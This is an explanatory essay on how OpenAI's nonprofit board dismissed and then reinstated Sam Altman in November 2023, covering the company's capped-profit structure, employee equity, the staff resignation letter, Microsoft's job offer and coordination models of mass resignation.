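# Employee equity and the threat of mass resignation as a check on AI company boards

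## OpenAI's board, its staff and their pay before November 2023

In November 2023 the board of a nonprofit corporation controlled OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, but he was back within five days, after nearly all of the staff had signed a letter saying that they might resign. Neither the staff nor the investors could vote on who sat on the board, so neither group had the formal power to overrule it. The episode raises the question of whether the board of any AI company with a similar arrangement can use its full legal power to dismiss a chief executive if the staff will not stay. The answer depends on how a charity came to run a company with outside investors, and on what its employees owned.

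### A charity with investors underneath it

Elon Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit. Its original goal was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI's own account, quoted in Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Donations funded it at first.

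By 2019 the directors had concluded that donations would not pay for the work. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained in a post (OpenAI, 2019) that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that the organisation would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers, and hiring and keeping talented people. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so the board placed the operating business in a new for-profit company under the nonprofit, moved most of the staff there, and let investors and employees hold stakes in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion.

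OpenAI called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit agreed in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples. It also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and employees, which would have made the nonprofit the main financial beneficiary.

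The nonprofit's board controlled every entity below it through a chain that *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reconstructs from tax filings and OpenAI's website. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which investors and employees held their stakes. In a limited partnership, the general partner governs, while the limited partners supply money and share in the profits. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another entity one level down, in which Microsoft was a minority owner.

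The board's power came from its management rights, so the nonprofit did not need to own much of the company. Outside investors could have bought much more of the company without gaining any of that power. Aprill and colleagues infer from a detail in the tax filings that the nonprofit's interest in the lower company was 50 per cent or less. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's later restructuring, cites 2023 reporting that put the nonprofit's equity at about 2 per cent, plus the right to all profits above the caps.

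Tax law gave the founders a reason to choose this structure, whatever their ideals. A charity can endanger its tax exemption by going into business with profit-seeking partners, and American courts and tax officials look at who controls the venture. In 2003, in a case about a hospital charity, St. David's Health Care Systems, a federal appeals court said it would presume that a partnership serves the charity's purposes if the charity keeps control. In a 2004 ruling, the tax authority approved a joint venture owned equally by a university and a video-training company. Each appointed half the directors, but only the university could approve the curriculum and the instructors. Aprill and colleagues found that OpenAI's lawyers went further than the 2004 ruling required by writing into the partnership agreement that charitable purposes came before the other participants' profits.

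A board whose first duty is to a stated public purpose rather than to shareholders' returns can be called a mission board. Such boards are rare in companies with outside investors. Fried and Reiter looked for other companies whose mission had been sharply at odds with investors' interests from the beginning, and found only Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. (Patagonia and Bosch also answer to mission-minded owners but have no investors of this kind.) The Ben & Jerry's directors had authority over the brand and its social mission, while the parent company, Unilever, kept operations and finance, whereas OpenAI's directors had authority over all of these areas.

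### What the directors owed, and to whom

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace or sue them. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors still owe the usual duties of care and loyalty, but they owe them to the charity in light of its purposes. They must be attentive and act for those purposes, not for themselves or anyone who hopes to profit.

OpenAI's purpose is worded slightly differently from document to document. The certificate of incorporation, as quoted by Aprill and colleagues, refers to research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". OpenAI usually says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, should benefit all of humanity. Fried and Reiter write that the 2019 restructuring removed the phrase about being unconstrained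 by financial return, but the tax return for 2021, as quoted by Aprill and colleagues, still included it. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed to a more sweeping statement in OpenAI's Charter, its published set of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The firm thought that such language, combined with the layered structure, may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they dismissed Altman. As directors of a nonprofit corporation, they still had the legal duties of that role.

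The agreement governing OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary explicitly put the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also said publicly that it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race in which safety suffered.

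According to OpenAI's 2019 post, every investor and employee signed an agreement that the obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. Staff had therefore agreed in writing that the board could act in ways that threatened the value of their holdings, as it later did.

Few outsiders could hold the board to account, and Fortune (2023) wrote that it "answers to no one". Fried and Reiter report that under the nonprofit's certificate, the directors were the corporation's only "members", so they alone could elect and remove directors. Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, lets only members sue on a charity's behalf, so the private parties best placed to sue the board were its own directors. Delaware's attorney general could step in to protect the charitable assets, and perhaps California's could too, though Aprill and colleagues describe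 Delaware as remarkably hands-off with nonprofits.

As a further safeguard, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay out profits. In the statement announcing Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) said that its independent directors held no equity.

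As its drafters intended, that rule meant an independent director had no investment of her own to protect when weighing a risky product launch. But it also put her in a very different position from the people she governed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, speculates that the board may have misread its staff because it was so removed from their daily experience and from the company's reliance on Microsoft. This explanation is hard to test because the directors said little in public about their reasoning.

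### Six directors, 770 employees and Microsoft

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora and had earlier been an executive at Facebook. Helen Toner was a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who also worked as a management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

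In March 2019 the board had eight members, including the investor Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had put money into the new partnership. By late 2023 Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky and Shivon Zilis had left and Toner had joined, leaving three insiders and three outsiders. Removing anyone required a simple majority of the six, so the outsiders needed one insider to vote with them.

OpenAI described the majority of its board as independent. Independent directors were plainly a majority of the four who remained after Altman and Brockman left the board. Whether they were a majority of the full board of six depends on whether Altman counts as independent. A commentary that Fried and Reiter cite counts him as an independent director at the time, barred from any financial interest, even though he was the chief executive.

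The partnership employed around 100 people in 2019 and about 770 by November 2023. Employees had no vote on the board and had not chosen the three directors who were their colleagues.

Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the operating company, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no power to appoint anyone to it. OpenAI's venture capital investors also lacked power over the company. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that they had a cut of future profits but "no actual control".

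OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's servers, and commentators believe that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment was credit for cloud computing rather than cash. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off, a remark that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites to show how dependent OpenAI was. The same chapter points out that the company's legal defences guarded against the wrong kind of pressure. They blocked the usual means by which shareholders press a board, such as lawsuits and director elections, but a supplier of computing power or a workforce that would be hard to replace can exert pressure without using those means.

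### What employees held, and what they could do

Equity is a stake in a company's value. Young technology companies pay in equity because they are short of cash, banks are reluctant to lend to them, and skilled engineers can demand high pay. Employees usually get stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares.

OpenAI gave its staff something else. As Sherwood News explains, employees received profit participation units, which were claims on a share of the for-profit company's future profits. The claims had a cap and carried no vote. Suppose that an engineer holds units worth one ten-thousandth of whatever profit the company distributes, with a cap of $1 million. If the company distributes $500 million, she receives $50,000. Once total distributions reach $10 billion she has hit her cap, and any further profit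 that would have come to her goes to the nonprofit. If the company never distributes anything, the units pay her nothing, and OpenAI's agreements left it free to put all of its cash back into research. (Since a restructuring in October 2025 the units have been history: according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same ordinary stock, though the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.)

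Vesting is the schedule by which an employee earns an equity grant by staying at the company. In the common version, nothing vests for a year, then a quarter of the grant vests at once, and the rest vests in small instalments over three more years. Someone with 400 units who leaves after eleven months keeps none. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps 150, with 100 from the first year and 50 from the next six months. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes how OpenAI later dropped the one-year wait to compete for engineers.

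Vested units don't become cash until somebody buys them. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so its staff depended on tender offers, in which investors or the company itself offer to buy equity from employees at a set price during a set period. If the price is $50 a unit and our engineer sells 100 of her 150 vested units, she receives $5,000 and keeps the other 50 in the hope of a better price later. Most of the venture firms that Mathews names among OpenAI's backers had invested by buying from employees in a tender offer in April 2023. Another tender offer was under way when the board dismissed Altman.

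Unlike salaried workers elsewhere, OpenAI's staff had received much of their pay as a claim on a company that might never distribute a profit. That claim was worth only what outsiders would pay for it, so an event that frightened buyers would quickly reduce the value of what employees held.

The remaining terms, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave (exit) or speak up from inside in the hope of changing something (voice). An engineer who thinks a product needs another month of safety tests can argue for the delay at a meeting or take a job at another company. She can also combine the two by telling her manager that she will leave unless the tests happen. Her complaint then carries more weight if her manager believes the threat and would struggle to replace her.

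OpenAI's staff could not elect or remove directors. Their agreements put the Charter ahead of their financial interests, but the board could not stop any of them from quitting.

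## The five days in which OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Sutskever, an insider, gave the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, the fourth vote they needed. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document and the text messages of the following days, which all became public through *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the charity's purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle who was right about November 2023.

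### Friday: the dismissal and the missing explanation

The directors told Altman on a video call at about noon on Friday that he was fired, and announced it publicly within the hour. According to the trial blog by Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he called this "a terrible way to execute" such a decision and that the directors replied it was too late to stop it. In the public statement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He quit the company that evening, and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

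Toner testified in court that the decision had "no one single cause". CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes her as describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

The directors had extensive written allegations against Altman that they did not share. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified on 1 October 2025 that he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions go away (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

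Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to the other people he named in it as witnesses, and he said in the deposition that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters in such cases. The directors had documents, but their case relied heavily on one executive, Murati, whom they had just put in charge of the company.

Murati did not defend the decision to her colleagues. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner complained that Murati could have supplied much of the justification herself. According to Field, Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." and testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much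 her own conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in 2023. He had given much less thought to the staff, and testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggested that the board misread its employees because it was remote from their daily work. That may be true of the three outside directors, but Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked among the employees and misread them too.

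### Saturday and Sunday: the talks that failed

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. OpenAI's executives also pressed the directors. Sutskever recalled a meeting in which they told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more bluntly.

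Toner's answer had some basis in OpenAI's earlier statement that it might merge with another organisation to avoid an unsafe race. But the board had not told the staff that Altman's conduct posed that kind of danger, so they could not judge whether the mission called for such a sacrifice. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would have agreed with her, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

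The directors also spoke to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described a call with Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said he was very unhappy about the idea of a merger, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner wrote that she had not arranged the call and disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors were supportive.

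On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. His text messages to Murati suggest that the two sides had been closer than their public positions implied. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Murati later told Altman that the directors had given her all their reasons why he could not be chief executive. He asked why, then, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". She answered only that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her.

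Murati had already told a director that she intended to rehire Altman and Brockman. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. The directors wrote in a statement that dismissing Altman was "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission, and Murati texted Nadella that she was not signing it. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator and reform the management team.

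Soon afterwards Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues to run a new AI research unit. Until then, employees who objected to the dismissal could leave for rival companies but had no obvious way to leave together. Now they could follow Altman to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power.

### The text of the letter

The staff letter became public on Monday 20 November, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces it in full. The employees described their work and its influence, then accused the directors of putting all of it at risk by the way they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They wrote that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati against the company's interests within two days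 of appointing her. They also repeated Toner's remark about the mission, but attributed it to the whole board and left out that she had been answering a warning from the executives.

The employees did not claim in the letter that Altman had been candid with the board. They objected to the process and the missing evidence, so someone with doubts about Altman could sign without vouching for him. They also did not mention pay, equity or the pending tender offer.

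Much of the middle of the letter describes negotiations that most of the signatories had not attended. According to the letter, the "leadership team" had listened to the board's concerns, asked for facts, suggested that the directors resign and worked "around the clock" for an agreement. An ordinary engineer could have learned this only from the executives, who were one side of the dispute. The first signature was Murati's. Most of those who signed below her complained of missing evidence without knowing that she had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo.

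The employees wanted all current directors to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor had been an executive at the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former Republican congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. Only directors could elect directors, so the staff were asking the board to choose its successors before resigning.

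The threat itself is less definite than most headlines made it. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft unit run by Altman and Brockman, and that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". They then wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board gave in. The second sentence sounds like an ultimatum, but it refers back to a step that they had only said they might take. Nobody resigned by signing, and the letter contains no date of departure and no terms for the jobs at Microsoft. An employee could have signed on Monday, turned up for work at OpenAI on Wednesday under the old board, and broken no binding promise. (Whether the staff would actually have gone is a separate question.)

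### How the letter spread and how many signed

During an exchange of 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman, whose job depended on the employees' letter, asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the directors. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman in control of AGI. Field does not say who drafted the letter, but Murati called it "our petition" in a message to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The campaign therefore had help from senior leaders, although that does not make the hundreds of signatures below Murati's insincere.

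Wired and the journalist Kara Swisher were the first to report the letter, according to The Guardian. Staff also posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several of them with hearts. The Guardian says the posts followed the letter's publication, but the South China Morning Post says they came before it, so they may have helped to gather signatures or only shown support for a letter that was already public.

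Reports from that Monday give very different totals, mostly because people were still signing. Neowin counted nearly 500 signatures from a staff of "over 700", and Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 out of 700. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* updated its count through the day, to more than 650 at 11:45 a.m., more than 700 at 2:11 p.m. and 737 at 6:58 p.m. By the end of the day the total was 747 out of 770, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times published as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Field's later figure of more than 750 also covers the following days.

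Reports also differed on the size of the staff. Five hundred signatures are 71 per cent of 700 employees but 65 per cent of 770. Most later reports used 770. On that basis, the share who had signed rose from about two-thirds in the morning to 97 per cent at night, leaving 23 people who had not.

Around 500 employees had signed the letter by the time the first reports appeared, when nobody could be sure that almost all staff would sign. Those who signed in the evening knew that nearly all of their colleagues already had. The final total includes both groups, so it overstates how many people were willing to take a risk by signing.

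### A director signs against his own board

On Sunday night, Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return as chief executive. By Monday morning, he had posted on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and signed the employees' letter calling for every director, including himself, to resign.

Losing Sutskever's support changed little in the board's vote count. The board had four members after the dismissal, and the other three were still a majority without him. The Irish Times reported on Monday that he had not said he would leave the board, and described the staff as threatening to quit unless the "three directors holding out" gave way. Those three could have kept Shear in office for as long as he was willing to stay.

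Sutskever's signature did more harm to the board's case because he had written the memo, supplied the fourth vote and defended the decision to employees. Once he changed sides, nobody inside the company with comparable standing was left to defend it, and the remaining directors were all outsiders who had said almost nothing in public about their reasons. Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. When he asked whether it was for real this time, she cited Sutskever's signature, but the three other directors held out for another day and a half.

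Sutskever said at the trial that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). "I felt like I put my life into it," he told the court (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*). He stood by his criticism of Altman and still thought that a company could not achieve a grand goal if its executives lacked correct information. But he also criticised his fellow directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting legal advice that "wasn't very good".

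Sutskever may have had other motives. The Irish Times reported that staff had put him under increasing pressure over the weekend. He also owned equity in OpenAI, and Musk's lawyer asked him whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing it. "I was not concerned," he answered, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. His own lawyer then told him not to say what he had thought it was worth. By May 2026 the stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED, but OpenAI's value had risen hugely by then, so the figure is a poor guide to what he stood to lose in 2023.

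### What investors and Microsoft added

Like the employees, the venture capital firms Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were trying to bring Altman back. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, publicly called on Shear to quit. Some investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. The South China Morning Post reported that this would have made it harder for the company to raise money and seemed intended to press the board to resign.

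Other investors looked into lawsuits. One person at a venture fund told the Financial Times that legal action could come "as soon as tomorrow", but did not say what form it would take. The investors had few legal rights against the nonprofit's board, so it is hard to see what legal action would have worked quickly. Thrive could apply pressure more directly through the tender offer, which it was ready to complete if Altman came back, though this worked mainly through the employees who hoped to sell their shares.

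Microsoft's role is much harder to separate from the staff's, because the employees based their threat on its job offer. Nadella said in interviews on Monday that he would back Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. People familiar with Microsoft's thinking said that it would accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance. Microsoft had no formal right to choose board members, but Nadella later testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for the new board. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined. Nadella called this input a set of suggestions.

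OpenAI's executives were not certain that Microsoft's offer would keep the staff together. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support, because it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had started his own AI company that year. Recruiters were already calling, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned from OpenAI. This weakened the board's position further, since employees who did not want to join Microsoft had other places to go.

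The order of events suggests that the prospect of losing the staff achieved what the investors could not achieve alone. Nadella and the other investors pushed all weekend, and the board responded by appointing Shear. After the job offer and the letter, the board settled within two days. But before the letter was published, the executives had already been warning of the company's destruction and the directors had been discussing Altman's return. Even on Monday evening, when 747 people had signed, the board was still prepared to find out whether they would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks.

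The directors' testimony does not fully explain why they changed their minds on Tuesday. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever directly in his deposition, but the released transcript breaks off before the answer. His evidence at trial suggests that he feared the company would collapse, and Republic World reported that he voted to reinstate Altman for that reason. He had changed sides a day before the others, so their reasons may have been different. Toner had told the executives that the mission might permit OpenAI's destruction, so fear of a collapse should have influenced her less. But if the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, the board would have kept control of a nearly empty company while the research continued under a chief executive it distrusted and could not oversee. That would not have served the mission as either side understood it.

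### The settlement and the review

Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company was in "intense discussions" that would resume in the morning. An agreement came late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, already Wednesday on the east coast. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of three, with Taylor as chair, the economist Lawrence Summers as a member, and D'Angelo keeping his seat. The agreement met the staff's main demand, but not everything in their letter.

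| What the staff asked for | What the settlement gave them | By the end of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed | D'Angelo was still a director |
| New independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor and Summers joined, and Hurd did not | Three more outside directors had joined |
| Altman back | He returned as chief executive, without a board seat | He was a director again |
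| Brockman back | He returned to the company, without a board seat | He was still off the board |

The four directors who had dismissed Altman had to take him back, and three of them lost their seats. They also failed to keep Shear, whom they had chosen two days earlier. But they secured terms meant to limit Altman's power after his return. He and Brockman stayed off the board, one of the four directors remained on it, and Altman agreed to an independent investigation of the events. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and neither the employees nor Microsoft gained a vote on its directors.

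In a statement on 30 November, Taylor (2023) wrote that the board would focus on stabilising the company, recruiting more directors and improving its governance procedures, and that he intended to step down once this transitional work was finished. He was still the chair in May 2026, when he testified at the trial and praised Altman as "forthright" with the board.

The protections against Altman's influence did not last as long. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The company released no written report, so employees who had complained in November that they had seen no evidence still could not read it. Sutskever, whom the lawyers had interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or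 Summers but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

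## What makes a threat of mass resignation believable

A threat to resign works only if the other side thinks people would carry it out. OpenAI's staff had said they might leave, and the directors had to guess how many would. In this kind of bargaining, each side's strength depends on what it would have left if the talks failed. The employees would have had jobs elsewhere, while the directors would have had a company without most of its staff. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone improved the employees' position and weakened the board's.

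### One employee's choice

An employee who objected to Altman's dismissal could stay, leave alone or leave with her colleagues. She was free to join a competitor, because California does not enforce agreements that prevent this. But if she left alone, she would give up her unvested equity and, if she was on an American work visa, would usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor. OpenAI would still have 769 other employees. Even the resignations of very senior people had not changed the directors' minds. According to GeekWire, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, was among those who quit with Brockman on the Friday night, and the board still appointed Shear two days later.

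An example with illustrative numbers shows how an engineer's choice changes when others might leave too. Suppose she holds equity worth $2 million at the price in the pending tender offer, and the equity will either keep this value or become worthless. Her salary would be the same anywhere. A job at Microsoft would also come with new equity, which she values at $800,000 because nobody has shown her the terms.

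| What happens | Chance that her OpenAI equity keeps its value | Value of staying | Value of the Microsoft job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | 90% | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Altman stays away and most colleagues remain | 50% | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Altman stays away and most colleagues leave | 10% | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

If Altman stays away, each employee does better by staying if her colleagues stay and leaving if they leave. Her decision therefore depends on what she expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Here, either nearly everyone staying or nearly everyone leaving would be a stable outcome.

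Let *q* be the probability she assigns to most of her colleagues leaving. The expected value of staying, in millions of dollars, is 1.0 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q*, or 1.0 − 0.8*q*. This falls below the $0.8 million from Microsoft once *q* is above 25 per cent. Without Microsoft's offer, her best alternative might be a job with equity worth $0.3 million, and she would leave only if *q* was above 87.5 per cent. Microsoft's offer therefore makes her willing to leave on much weaker evidence that her colleagues will leave too.

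She might also sign a letter threatening to leave while hoping she never has to. Suppose Altman has a 20 per cent chance of returning if nobody writes a letter, and everyone stays if he does not. Her position is then worth 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 1.0, or $1.16 million. If the staff send a letter and all leave when it fails, her position is worth $(0.8 + *p*) million, where *p* is the chance that the letter succeeds. She gains from the letter if *p* is above 36 per cent, even though she would be worse off if it failed than if everyone had stayed without sending one.

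Sutskever's reversal fits this pattern. He signed to save the company and told the court that "it was a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

The example covers only financial motives. An engineer who admired Altman or was angry at the board's silence would need less persuading to leave, and one who shared the directors' worries would need more.

### How the list grew

The staff letter helped with the coordination problem in two ways. Employees threatened to resign only if the board refused, so signers stood to lose little if it gave in. They could also see how many others had signed before giving up anything themselves. A crowdfunding campaign works similarly, since nobody pays until enough people have pledged, although the letter set no minimum number of signatures.

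In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how such numbers can grow. He gave each person a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person will. In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square. One will riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

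He then replaced the person whose threshold was one with somebody whose threshold was two. Now the first person riots and nobody joins, even though this crowd's feelings are almost identical to those of the crowd that rioted.

On this model, the 747 signatures are weak evidence of how strongly the typical OpenAI employee felt, since many could have signed only because several hundred others already had. Who signs first also matters a great deal. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that Murati, Sutskever and several other leaders had signed by the time the count was just above 500. An employee waiting for a sign that it was safe to join could get it from her managers' signatures, though she might also have felt that they expected her to sign.

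Signing became safer as the list grew, because the board could punish five signatories but could not dismiss 500 and keep the company running. Refusing became riskier, because the number of employees who had not signed fell from 670, when the list had 100 names, to 23 by Monday night, and Altman could easily find out who they were if he came back. Even if he would not have punished anyone, the worry that he might could have been enough to make people sign. Each new name also made a mass departure look more likely, which reduced the expected value of equity for anyone who stayed. By that evening, even an employee who privately agreed with the board had reasons to sign.

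People can have one threshold for signing and a much higher one for leaving. An employee might sign once 100 colleagues had signed, but resign only after 400 had handed in their notice. The directors could count the signatures but could not observe the signers' thresholds for leaving.

### What Microsoft had promised

Microsoft prepared quickly for the transfer. By Saturday evening, a day after the dismissal, its president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stood for "responsible artificial intelligence"). GeekWire reports from court files that Microsoft could submit them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and take the other steps needed to support Altman.

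The terms for ordinary employees were much vaguer. On Monday, Nadella said that OpenAI's staff were in the process of coming on board, but The Decoder (2023) noted that he did not explain what this meant. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, made the first clear public promise about pay when he told OpenAI's staff on X that "if needed, you have a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* dates the post to Tuesday, by which time 747 people had already signed. They may have heard more in private, but Monday's public job offer included no pay figure.

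"Matches your compensation" also leaves unclear whether Microsoft would replace all of an employee's equity units or only the unvested ones, and whether it would value them at the price before or after Altman's dismissal. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, guessed at the time that key staff would receive Microsoft shares vesting over several years, with packages above $10 million for those who had been at OpenAI longest. That would have been generous, but employees who were about to have a chance to sell their OpenAI units would instead have had to wait for the Microsoft shares to vest.

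Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in a deposition. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although the real amounts would have varied enormously. According to GeekWire, the money would have matched employees' pay and unvested equity. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) instead describes a plan to acquire the equity stakes of those who moved, and attributes the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders. GeekWire's account is more specific and draws on the files themselves, so it is probably more reliable. If it is right, a long-serving engineer's vested units would have stayed in OpenAI as the company lost its staff.

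The estimate was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, so the employees had reason to wonder whether Microsoft would pay. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft would have to build a new research organisation while part of its existing investment might become worthless. But Nadella thought it would be worse if the staff went to competitors. At the trial he said, "We wanted to hang on to the band" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to keep its promise, which made it easier to believe than an appeal to friendship.

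Other companies made narrower offers. CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says* quotes Benioff's offer to match cash and equity at Salesforce for researchers who had already resigned. A lawyer or a customer support worker at OpenAI could not rely on it, and a researcher would have had to give up her job first. Microsoft's offer covered everyone and did not require anyone to resign first, so it suited a letter that nearly the whole staff could sign.

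### Why the board could not simply let OpenAI fail

Someone who can tolerate failure is normally hard to threaten with it. Toner had told the executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which an ordinary company's directors could hardly have told their shareholders. If closing OpenAI would have stopped its research, the staff's threat might have had little force against a board willing to accept that result.

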